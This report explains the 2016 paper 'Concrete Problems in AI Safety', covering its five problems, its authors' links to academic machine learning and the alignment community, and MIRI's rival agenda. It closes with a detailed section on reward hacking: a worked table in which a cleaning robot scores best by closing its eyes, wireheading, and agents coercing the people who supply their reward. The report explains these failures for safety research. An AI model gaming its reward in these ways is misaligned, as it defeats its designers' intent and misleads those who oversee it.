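# The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": what became of its five problems and who deserves the credit

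## The paper, its five problems, and the terms used here

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (June 2016), is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (then Google's deep learning research group), OpenAI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. They set out five research problems: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. For each one, they reviewed earlier work and suggested approaches and experiments, but did not run the experiments.

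From the start, it was unclear how much of this was new. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that "many of the problems are not new" and said the novelty lay in studying them in cutting-edge systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, wrote in its newsletter of "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". Both descriptions can be true, since a new agenda can be made up of old problems.

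Two groups have a claim to the credit. Academic machine learning consists of the researchers who publish on learning algorithms in the field's conferences and journals, whoever employs them. The alignment community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers motivated mainly by long-term risk from very capable AI. Amodei and colleagues called part of it the "Futurist Community". The groups overlap. Karnofsky (2016) welcomed the paper in a post of the same title, on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder in the alignment community. He described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisors.

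*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the paper turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda, from which the main lines of safety work emerged, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. That overstates the paper's role in interpretability. Amodei and colleagues did not count it among their five problems. They listed it as a related topic, under "transparency", and cited four earlier works on it.

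On the other side, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that academic language researchers are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability who "reinvent" existing methods. Some of the dispute is about blame. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) treats the paper as an early step in the alignment community's turn towards pragmatic, empirical work, and argues that this turn helped the leading companies build more capable AI in the name of safety. If Ngo is right, anyone who takes credit for that work also shares responsibility for its consequences.

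### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Most machine learning is supervised learning. Engineers collect inputs paired with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the given ones.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. It acts in an environment, and a rule called the reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score. The agent shifts towards whatever behaviour brings the most reward over time. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score.

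Both methods have an objective function, the quantity that training pushes up or down. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that anyone who can ask an expert only one question about a learning algorithm ask what its objective function is. This is good advice because training depends only on that quantity. If the designer cared about something but left it out of the formula, the program gets no signal about it.

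Many goals, such as giving helpful answers, can't be scored by a written rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned score instead. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. That prediction then serves as the reward. The reward model only approximates what people want, so it can be wrong in ways that a game score cannot.

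The 2016 paper relies on this vocabulary. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that machine learning researchers long assumed that an agent's goals come from its reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language fit poorly into their framework. Amodei and colleagues used the framework their readers already had. Each of their five problems concerns either an objective function or the process of learning to satisfy one.

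### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. A longer version in their introduction lists three ways the design can be poor: the designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make some other error in implementing the machine learning. In both versions, they picture a designer who has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and builds a system for it that then does something harmful and unexpected.

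The paper uses intent to distinguish accidents from security problems and abuse. If a criminal fools a robot's camera to get past it, that is a security problem. If a criminal owns the robot and sends it to break into a building, that is abuse. If the robot does harm although everyone involved means well, that is an accident. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also sets aside privacy, fairness and economic effects, but describes them as worthwhile topics that are often closely related.

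The definition covers accidents of any scale, from a broken vase to an overloaded power grid. The authors chose this breadth because public discussion had dwelt on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective, and they thought people could discuss accidents productively without them. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter in future systems.

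David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who counts himself a member of the alignment community, sees the paper's broad framing as strategic. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he describes the label "AI safety" as an effort, from about 2015, to make work on extinction risk respectable by broadening it to ordinary matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives the 2016 paper as an example. The paper's stated reason was that practical work on current systems would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks. The two accounts are compatible, since a broad framing can be both good research policy and good public relations.

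"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats its five problems as research problems rather than a list of bugs because it looks for general causes of failure. The phrase "poor design" may sound like a charge against individual engineers, but the paper argues against that reading in its discussion of reward hacking. It points to the same kinds of failure in advertising systems, evolved circuits and game-playing agents, and concludes that looking for general causes is more fruitful than treating each bad objective function as one designer's mistake and fixing it case by case.

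### Where the design fails

The paper groups its problems by where in the process things go wrong and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the objective itself is wrong, and even an agent with unlimited data and flawless learning would do harm because the objective rewards the harm or doesn't penalize it. Side effects occur when the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world. The robot knocks over a vase, for example, because it can clean faster that way. Reward hacking occurs when the agent can satisfy the objective in an easy way that defeats its purpose. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can disable its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. One way to tell the two problems apart is to check whether the room is clean afterwards. The robot that broke the vase did clean the room, but the robot that disabled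 its vision left the dirt where it was.

In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, but checking is too impractical to do often. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything would settle most cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object on the floor (it "would be annoying", as Olah put it). So it has to extrapolate from a few answers, and may do so badly.

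Safe exploration and distributional shift remain problems even when the objective is right. The system would behave well if its beliefs about the world were correct, but it has learned too little or learned from poor data. Safe exploration is a problem because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of these do damage that outweighs anything the agent learns. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

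Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Behavior that worked well for the robot in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. The authors worried especially about silent failures, in which the system performs badly while its confidence stays high. Supervised learning has this problem as well. OpenAI gave the example of an image classifier, which should signal uncertainty when given a new kind of picture. An ordinary classifier would apply what it had learned anyway.

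These problems overlap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that side effects and reward hacking become more likely when designers replace a thorough evaluation with a quick one. A detailed inspection of the office would catch dirt hidden under the rug, but a quick check for visible dirt would not. One way to make exploration safer is to have a person approve each risky action, but then human attention runs short, which is the problem of scalable oversight. A single failure can therefore belong under two or three headings, and whoever fixes it can claim progress on all of them.

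"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also doesn't present all five problems as equally new. It calls safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of them and reports a sizable literature on distributional shift, so much of its discussion of both reviews earlier work. It reports less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and describes its own suggestions for them as preliminary. By the paper's own account, then, a claim that it opened up a subject is weakest for safe exploration and distributional shift.

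### Why the authors expected the problems to grow

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites three trends in AI as reasons to study its five problems, even if they were minor in 2016.

The first was the growing promise of reinforcement learning. An agent's actions change what it encounters next, whereas a supervised learning program's answers do not. Some of the problems hardly exist outside reinforcement learning (a program that never acts has nothing to explore), and others, including distributional shift and scalable oversight, become more complicated in it.

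Agents and their environments were also becoming more complex. A richer environment contains more things to break, and an agent may need some sophistication before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. According to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", few people had studied such problems before, perhaps because earlier systems were too simple to show them.

The third trend was increasing autonomy. A speech recogniser gives its output to a person, who can ignore it, but a program that runs an industrial process acts directly, and people may be unable to correct it or even follow what it is doing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes all three trends as adding to the risk of accidents, which could also happen without them.

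The forecast about reinforcement learning has held up, though by a route the paper did not describe. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how companies have trained language models after the initial phase of learning from text. In 2022 and 2023 the standard recipe was a single pipeline of supervised learning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. In 2025, with the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1, large-scale reinforcement learning became the centrepiece. The 2016 paper is mostly about robots, games and classifiers, and mentions only in passing the language models in which reinforcement learning would matter most.

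### Levels of practice and kinds of credit

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Such a company's statement that it "works on" reward hacking is vague, so this report distinguishes three levels of practice.

Suppose a company sells the office robot and is worried that it will break vases. The company *measures* the problem if it counts the breakages in test offices and reports the figure. It *applies* a method if it tries to reduce breakages, for instance by adding a penalty for them to the reward function. It *requires* a good result if a bad one can stop a training run or hold back a release. A company can do one of these without the others. It might add the penalty and never check whether it works, or publish the figure every year and sell the robot however high the figure is. Requirements are the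 hardest for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell whether a company would enforce a rule until a product fails it.

There are also four kinds of credit: for naming a problem, for proposing a method to address it, for showing that the method works, and for putting the method into use.

Suppose an online shop trains a program to handle customer complaints and rewards it for every complaint it closes. In 2009 Ana, who writes on an internet forum, pointed out that a program with this reward would learn to close complaints without solving them, a fault she called "false closing". In 2013 Bruno, a doctoral student, suggested giving the reward a week later, and only if the customer had not complained again. His paper contained an argument and a small simulation. In 2018 Chen, at a company laboratory, tried the delay on four million real complaints, and false closings fell from 12% to 1%.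 Dora, an engineer at the shop, read Chen's results and built the delay into the product.

Ana, Bruno, Chen and Dora each have a claim to credit for the fix for false closing. Ana's friends will say that nobody would have looked for a fix if she had not described the problem. Bruno's supervisor will say that the idea was Bruno's and that this settles the question. Chen can reply that many ideas work in small simulations, and that nobody had good reason to believe in this one until her experiment. Dora can add that no customer was better off until she did her part. The four may agree on every date and fact, but more research into who did what in which year will not bring them to a single answer, because they are answering different questions.

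The same holds for communities. Ana belongs to one, Bruno to another, and Chen may belong partly to both. Somebody who says that "the alignment community" or "academia" solved false closing has picked one of the four kinds of credit, usually without saying so.

Small changes to the story would change who gets credit. If Bruno had never read Ana's post, she would still get credit for naming the fault first, but none for his remedy, because her post did not lead to it. If he had taken the delay from an old study of factory bonuses, credit for proposing it would go to that study, and he would get credit for seeing that it applied to a learning program. Amodei and colleagues often borrowed in this way in the 2016 paper. One of their explanations of reward hacking, Goodhart's law, comes from economics (a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target), and some of their suggestions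 on distributional shift come from econometrics, the statistics of economic data.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported no experiments and put nothing into use, so it can be credited directly only with naming problems and proposing methods. It noted that others had informally discussed a version of the side-effects problem under the heading of "low impact agents", and it described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", an older term for an agent tampering with its own reward signal. Later papers and products, some by the same researchers who wrote the 2016 paper, showed that methods worked and put them into use. Linking any of this later work to the paper requires evidence beyond the order of the dates.

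## Who wrote the paper and what each community brought

Four of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were also advising Open Philanthropy, though its title page alone makes it look like the work of academic machine learning. Crediting the paper to one community or the other requires knowing what the authors had done before June 2016, where their ideas came from and who welcomed the paper.

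### The six authors

The affiliations below come from the paper's title page. They differ from those in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview with Dario Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The interview places Paul Christiano at Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt at OpenAI, apparently because of misplaced commas in a list that Amodei gave aloud.

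Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, shared first authorship with Chris Olah, and both worked at Google Brain. Amodei had trained as a physicist. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he took a doctorate in biophysics because he wanted to understand intelligence by studying the brain. By the end of a short postdoc, he thought building parts of an intelligence was a better way to understand it. He helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin, at the Chinese company Baidu before moving to Google. He left Google for OpenAI in July 2016, weeks after the paper appeared.

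He was in contact with the alignment community before he began his career in machine learning. In October 2013, while a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, he joined Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky for a long discussion with MIRI about its strategy. MIRI (2014) described all three visitors in its summary of the meeting as members of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and raised much of the early concern about AI risk.

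Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Open Philanthropy, in an early report on the risks of advanced AI, named him and Amodei as scientific advisors and described some of their concerns. Steinhardt thought that as automated systems grew more complex, people might become unable to understand them or intervene, and so lose control over government and the economy. Amodei, then at Baidu, thought that governments' use of advanced AI, which might even upset nuclear deterrence, could be one of the most serious and least studied risks. Both men had therefore considered large-scale risks before the 2016 paper, whose examples include small accidents involving vases and wet mops.

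Of the six authors, Christiano, at the University of California, Berkeley, had the longest record in the alignment community and is the hardest to present as a representative of academic machine learning in 2016. At the 2013 meeting, MIRI's director reported that Christiano was still developing mathematics from a November 2012 workshop (transcript in MIRI, 2014). Christiano also wrote the blog "AI Control", the only work under his name that the 2016 paper cites. While he worked on the paper, he was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which Elon Musk had given $10 million to pass on to researchers. He did a minority of the work as a contractor, partly at OpenAI.

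Olah entered the field without an undergraduate degree. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults in his life accepted his plans only after someone had given him $100,000 to pursue them. He had applied for the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on projects instead of going to college. At Google Brain, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to another interview, he helped create the DeepDream visualisations, strange pictures that show what a neural network has learned to look for. Before the 2016 paper, Open Philanthropy had consulted Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt about machine learning and about research goals that industry was neglecting. Olah's documented tie to the alignment community is therefore that a funder asked him for expert advice. We can infer less about his own views from this than we can about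 Amodei's and Steinhardt's from the 2013 meeting.

John Schulman, at OpenAI, worked on reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2015 paper he led, on training agents to control complicated movements, as a sign that existing algorithms already contained something close to a reward predictor. Dan Mané was one of three authors from Google Brain. MIRI (2016) named Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt as the four authors who advised Open Philanthropy, and mentioned Schulman and Mané separately. This is weak evidence about what Schulman and Mané believed, since people can worry about long-term risk without advising a foundation.

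### An argument with MIRI

Some of the paper's ideas came up in an earlier form in the discussions of 2013 and early 2014. Those discussions were contentious, and Karnofsky opened the October meeting by telling MIRI that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad its strategy seemed to them.

One dispute was about how to get academics to work on safety. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt thought it was enough to describe a problem in plain English, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow and its best-known writer, thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% to 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else. Amodei and Karnofsky also thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. The 2016 paper reads like a test of Amodei and Steinhardt's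 position. It describes five problems mostly in prose, proposes some experiments and leaves the formal work to others.

Steinhardt and Amodei were more sceptical of the danger than their later paper suggests. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is supposed to make people happy but maximises the number of smiling faces, and so fills the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that such failures seemed implausible to them. Less than three years later, they co-wrote a paper with a section on this kind of failure, which it calls reward hacking. The summary is too brief to show whether they had changed their minds or still doubted that such a failure could happen on a cosmic scale while accepting everyday cases.

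Yudkowsky also raised a form of distributional shift. Steinhardt had said he doubted that an algorithm which had given good policies 10,000 times would suddenly suggest a terrible one. Yudkowsky replied, in MIRI's transcript, that the problem was changes of context, because 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same distribution. But distributional shift already had a large academic literature, and Amodei had seen it himself when speech recognisers trained on clear American speech failed on accents and noise, so the paper's section on it should not be traced to this exchange.

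The clearest forerunner of the paper's framing is a January 2014 conversation between Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Steinhardt said that to interest other researchers in AI safety, he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He recommended thinking about a sliding scale from existing systems to those a few decades away, and showing researchers a well-defined next problem to work on. He said they did not first have to accept MIRI's views about self-improving AI, and that he did not accept all of them himself.

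Steinhardt's framing reappears in the 2016 paper, which defines accidents as harm from "poor design", argues from growing autonomy and does not rest its case on superintelligence. Muehlhauser replied to Steinhardt that he had once drafted something with the same framing, under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He said some people had been unenthusiastic because they feared the framing would draw researchers into work of hardly any value for the long-term problem. Muehlhauser expected strongly self-improving AI to differ in kind from a self-driving car, because nobody could simply test it, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

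### What the authors acknowledged

The paper's acknowledgements include people from both sides. The authors thank Jeff Dean, Ian Goodfellow and Quoc Le, all known for their work on neural networks. They also thank Karnofsky and his colleagues Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI. They thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish. David Krueger, who later described the paper's broad framing as strategic, was among those who gave detailed feedback, so he was better placed than most to judge the authors' motives.

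Amodei and colleagues write in their section on related efforts that informal writing on safety by two of them inspired parts of the paper. The two sources were Steinhardt's essay on long-term and short-term challenges and Christiano's blog, and the discussion of scalable oversight relies heavily on the blog. Both writers had ties to the alignment community, so some of that community's informal writing went directly into the paper.

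The paper's description of that community is much more distant. "Concrete Problems" warns that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and it cites two critics of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might destroy them. The "Futurist Community" gets one paragraph near the end, next to a paragraph on engineers who prove that aircraft collision-avoidance systems work as intended. It credits MIRI with having studied several of the issues the paper discusses, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and remarks that the community had not focused much on modern machine learning. A reader who knew only this passage would take the authors for outsiders, because it doesn't mention that two of them had debated strategy with MIRI and a third had worked on MIRI's mathematics.

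The distance could reflect disagreement, a wish to be read by machine learning researchers, or both. Steinhardt's 2014 comments support both explanations. He disagreed with some of MIRI's claims and thought that leading with them put researchers off.

Safe exploration and distributional shift, the two problems with a sizable earlier literature, belonged mainly to academic machine learning and neighbouring fields such as statistics and control theory. On side effects and reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites more work from the alignment community, including Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on agents that have little impact. But it also takes examples for these problems from academic studies of online advertising and evolved circuits. Anyone dividing credit between the communities would therefore have to do it problem by problem, and even then the division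 would be inexact.

### Amodei's own account

In August 2016 Amodei told Conn and Seth Baum, who runs a small institute on global catastrophic risk, how he had come to the paper. He began with failures in machine learning. Speech recognisers could be nearly as good as a person but fail badly on accented speech. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which he blamed on a flawed classifier and unrepresentative training data. When he became interested in reinforcement learning, he thought it created many more opportunities for such failures.

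He then looked for earlier work. The machine learning literature had studies of most of the problems that worried him, but they were scattered. Researchers on one problem rarely referred to researchers on another, many papers dealt with a single application, and much of the work predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to review it all in one place and bring it up to date. He had also been reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and wrote about AI smarter than humans. He found their work thought-provoking but wanted to keep to systems that already were being built or would be within a few years. The paper was meant to fill the gap between these two bodies of work.

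This account supports the claim that the paper drew on both communities, and it comes from the person best placed to know, but it is incomplete. Amodei said he had been "aware of the work" of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. By then he had also argued with Yudkowsky in person, at a meeting whose edited transcript runs to 62 pages, and had spent some time advising a funder on AI risk. Listeners could easily have concluded that he was a speech engineer who had come across some philosophy by chance.

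He called his disagreement with the long-term-risk writers "more tactical". He said many of the scenarios they feared were side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than people. But he thought progress came from an "empirical feedback loop", which no one could yet run on a superintelligent machine. In such a loop, a researcher suspects a fault, tests for it, finds the suspicion only partly right and tries again.

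"Tactical" seems too mild a word, because Amodei and some people at MIRI disagreed about how likely disaster was and how hard it would be to avoid. In 2017 he told Wiblin that he disagreed with people there who thought disaster was the default outcome, or that avoiding it would require solving "some incredibly hard math problem". He thought the destruction of humanity was possible and worth taking precautions against, but that things might well turn out fine. The choice of research methods partly depends on who is right. Experiments on weak systems are an excellent plan if the danger is moderate and shows up early in such systems, but they will miss the worst failures if those appear only in systems too powerful to correct.

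### How people received it

Most of what is known about how AI researchers received the paper in 2016 comes from the same interview. Amodei told Conn and Baum that the response had been better than he expected. He singled out Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly disputed warnings about long-term risk. According to Amodei, a news article quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper had answered them by posing problems that someone could sit down and write a paper about.

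Etzioni was sceptical about superintelligence, but he had favoured work on safety for more than twenty years, so his approval was less of a change of mind than it might seem. In a 1994 paper that Amodei and colleagues cite, he and Daniel Weld urged AI researchers to find ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm a human being. Amodei was also describing the reception of his own paper two months after it came out. When Baum asked whether anyone had objected, Amodei said he had met nobody who thought such problems should be left alone. Baum suggested that indifference might be the greater obstacle, and Amodei agreed that he had heard researchers call safety someone else's job. He did not mind if many of them felt that way, as long as enough others worked on it.

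The alignment community's approval is better documented. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was "very excited" and recommended the paper both as evidence that risks from advanced AI were tractable and as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund. The recommendation was important for the field because researchers could see from it where money might be available. It carries less weight as a judgement of quality, since Open Philanthropy was praising its own advisors. MIRI (2016) called the agenda very promising in its newsletter and also noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review.

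### MIRI's list of problems

In July 2016 MIRI announced its own machine learning research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on this agenda and the rest on its older, more mathematical one. In the announcement, *New paper*, MIRI included a chart matching the new agenda's eight problems with the five in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but warned that some of the matches were very rough.

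| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Nearest problem on MIRI's list | What MIRI wanted to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | How to make a system pursue goals about the world, and not about its own sensory data |
| Side effects | Impact measures | Which penalties lead a system to reach its goal with the least disturbance |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | How to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its work |
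| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | How to make a system notice, and report, that its training data leave a new case open |
| Safe exploration | None | |

Four problems on MIRI's list had no counterpart in "Concrete Problems": imitating humans reliably, forming conservative concepts, "mild optimization" and averting instrumental incentives. MIRI explained conservative concepts with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat counts as food. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask, but one with conservative concepts would assume that cats aren't food, because recognising too few foods does less harm than recognising too many. Mild optimization means building systems that do a job reasonably well and then stop, instead of searching for the best possible result.

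Averting instrumental incentives means preventing a system from acquiring reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources, whatever its goal. This problem is the one most closely tied to fears about very capable AI. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent whose reward depends on a person might have an incentive to coerce that person, but they don't give the problem its own heading. Safe exploration, which has no counterpart in MIRI's chart, is the problem that academic machine learning researchers had studied most. The two lists overlap, and the problems found on only one of them reflect what that list's community already cared about.

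MIRI thought the two agendas differed mainly in where they started. Its own, older agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, since those would probably need the most work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" started with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, since those were easiest to connect with other AI research. MIRI assumed that both lists consisted of long-term problems, although the 2016 paper had introduced its own as practical ones.

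The overlap isn't evidence that two groups discovered the same problems independently, because people who talk regularly tend to produce similar lists. Taylor had discussed the paper with its authors, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. But MIRI's agenda was not simply a response to the paper, since MIRI had announced its turn to machine learning in May 2016, a month before the paper came out.

### Two groups, or people who belonged to both?

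Amodei and Steinhardt are better described as already belonging to both groups whose knowledge the paper combined, machine learning researchers and people worried about long-term risk, than as members of separate groups who met to work on it. By June 2016 each had spent more than two years discussing AI risk with MIRI or a funder while doing technical work at a company or a university. A year later, the blogger jefftk was looking into the risks of superintelligence and sought out Amodei because Amodei was both a machine learning researcher and concerned about the danger (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017).

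Olah fits the same description less clearly, and Christiano fits it in the opposite direction, since he came from the alignment community and was moving towards machine learning. The rest of the story is better described as a meeting between groups. Schulman and Mané contributed as machine learning researchers, Google backed the work, and people with very different concerns commented on it.

People in the alignment community did not always agree with its best-known institute, MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked the four advisors who had co-written the paper to help it assess MIRI's older, mathematical research. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the resulting grant, two of the four reviewed each of four papers in detail, outside academics reviewed three or more of them, and the reviewers on the whole found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized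 the discussion as finding that the total output was about what one might expect from a bright graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that this line of research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the research.

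Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering and rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI's executives had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, and MIRI replied that two of the papers had led to a more important result that was not yet written up. The dispute was within the alignment community, between people who wanted to start with theory and people who wanted to start with experiments on existing systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was on the experimental side, as most academic machine learning researchers would have been.

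In the same review, Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with early work on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values. MIRI had written about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, and Open Philanthropy believed that very few others were paying it much attention at the time. Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of that work. So the four authors, or most of them, thought MIRI deserved credit for naming the problem early, even though they doubted that its methods would solve it.

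## Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way that defeats its designer's intent. Amodei and colleagues introduce the problem with a buffer overflow, a programming fault that lets data be written outside the memory set aside for it. An agent that found such a fault in its own reward function could use it to give itself an enormous score. The learning algorithm would treat this like any other success, because it measures success only by the score.

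An ordinary mistake lowers the agent's reward. If the office robot mistakes a coffee stain for part of the carpet's pattern and doesn't clean it, the robot loses points, as long as the reward function registers the stain. More training with the same reward function tends to correct such mistakes, but it makes reward hacks more frequent because hacks earn points.

Goodhart's law explains some reward hacking but isn't the same thing. The law concerns measures that people turn into targets, and it applies to schools and hospitals as much as to machines. Reward hacking is something an agent does, and it can have other causes, such as a buffer overflow or another software bug.

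Wireheading is the narrower case in which an agent tampers with the reward signal itself. A game-playing program that collects points by an absurd route is hacking its reward, but a program that changes the stored score is wireheading. The DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction between gaming an objective and "reward tampering". The distinction can be hard to draw, as the post shows with the example of a traffic system meant to satisfy its users. The system can give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both bring high reward, but the nudging changes the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

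### A robot that closes its eyes

Suppose the office has ten messes, and the robot loses 2 points for every mess it can see at the end of its shift. It also loses 1 point for every mess it cleans, because cleaning takes time and supplies, and it loses half a point for closing its eyes.

| What the robot does | Messes it sees at the end | Score | Messes really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −20 | 10 |
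| Cleans everything | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Closes its eyes | 0 | −0.5 | 10 |

Each part of this reward function looks sensible, and the robot earns more reward by cleaning than by doing nothing. But it earns even more by closing its eyes, so a robot that learns well will end up doing that.

One might try capping the robot's reward, so that any score above some level is replaced with that level. A cap of 0 changes nothing, because all the scores are already below 0. With a cap of −5, closing its eyes earns the robot −5 and cleaning still earns −10. With a cap of −10, the two are tied, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. No cap can put cleaning ahead, because a cap can shrink or close the gap between two scores but can't reverse their order.

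Capping does work against very large rewards that are rare. If a glitch gives a million points one time in a thousand, trying it yields 1,000 points on average, far more than the 50 from doing the task as intended. With a cap of 100, it yields a tenth of a point on average. Amodei and colleagues recommend capping only for cases like this, and warn that the designer may have to cap the total reward, not just the reward at each step.

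The designer could also raise the robot's penalty for closing its eyes. If the penalty is 11 points, the robot will clean ten messes, because it loses only 10 points by doing so. But on a day with twelve messes, it would lose 12 points by cleaning, so it closes its eyes again. The robot might also find that it can throw a rug over the dirt, which the designer set no penalty for.

### Six causes

Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking, and the robot that closes its eyes illustrates the one they call partially observed goals. The robot's goal is a clean office, but it sees the office only through a camera, whereas researchers usually assume that an agent receives its reward directly. In theory, a designer can always replace a reward based on the state of the world with an equivalent one based only on the robot's actions and observations. That reward function would have to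 keep track of things like messes that were in view before the robot closed its eyes, and Amodei and colleagues think such functions are often too complicated to use.

Complicated systems are another source of reward hacking. Longer programs have more bugs, and a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have a workable hack among them. As an extreme example, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions that an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario.

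Some rewards are also abstract. No one can write a formula for whether a customer was treated politely, so engineers may train a neural network to judge it. Researchers can fool such networks with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to produce a wrong answer. If the network gives far too high a score to even one strange kind of input, an agent that searches hard enough may find it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with a cleaning robot. The robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach, and it could then pour the bleach down the drain. The paper describes feedback loops as a special case of the same law. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, they become more popular still. An advertisement that gets a brief burst of clicks can then become permanently dominant, and clicks no longer show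 which advertisements are useful.

Finally, any reward, even the score of a board game, has to be computed in something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent that can act widely enough could tamper with that hardware. This "environmental embedding" makes wireheading possible. Amodei and colleagues worried most about cases where a person supplies the reward and the agent could coerce them.

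The six causes overlap, and most could arguably be treated as cases of Goodhart's law. The list is useful because the causes need different fixes. Keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach protects the score from tampering, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from wasting bleach if its reward depends on how much it uses.

### Earlier sources

Engineers ran into reward hacking long before 2016. One group used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-scoring designs, to design a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. The paper's example of feedback loops in advertising came from research on commercial systems, where the loops reduced revenue. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dust so it can collect it again.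 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses almost the same example, a robot that makes messes so it can clean them up.

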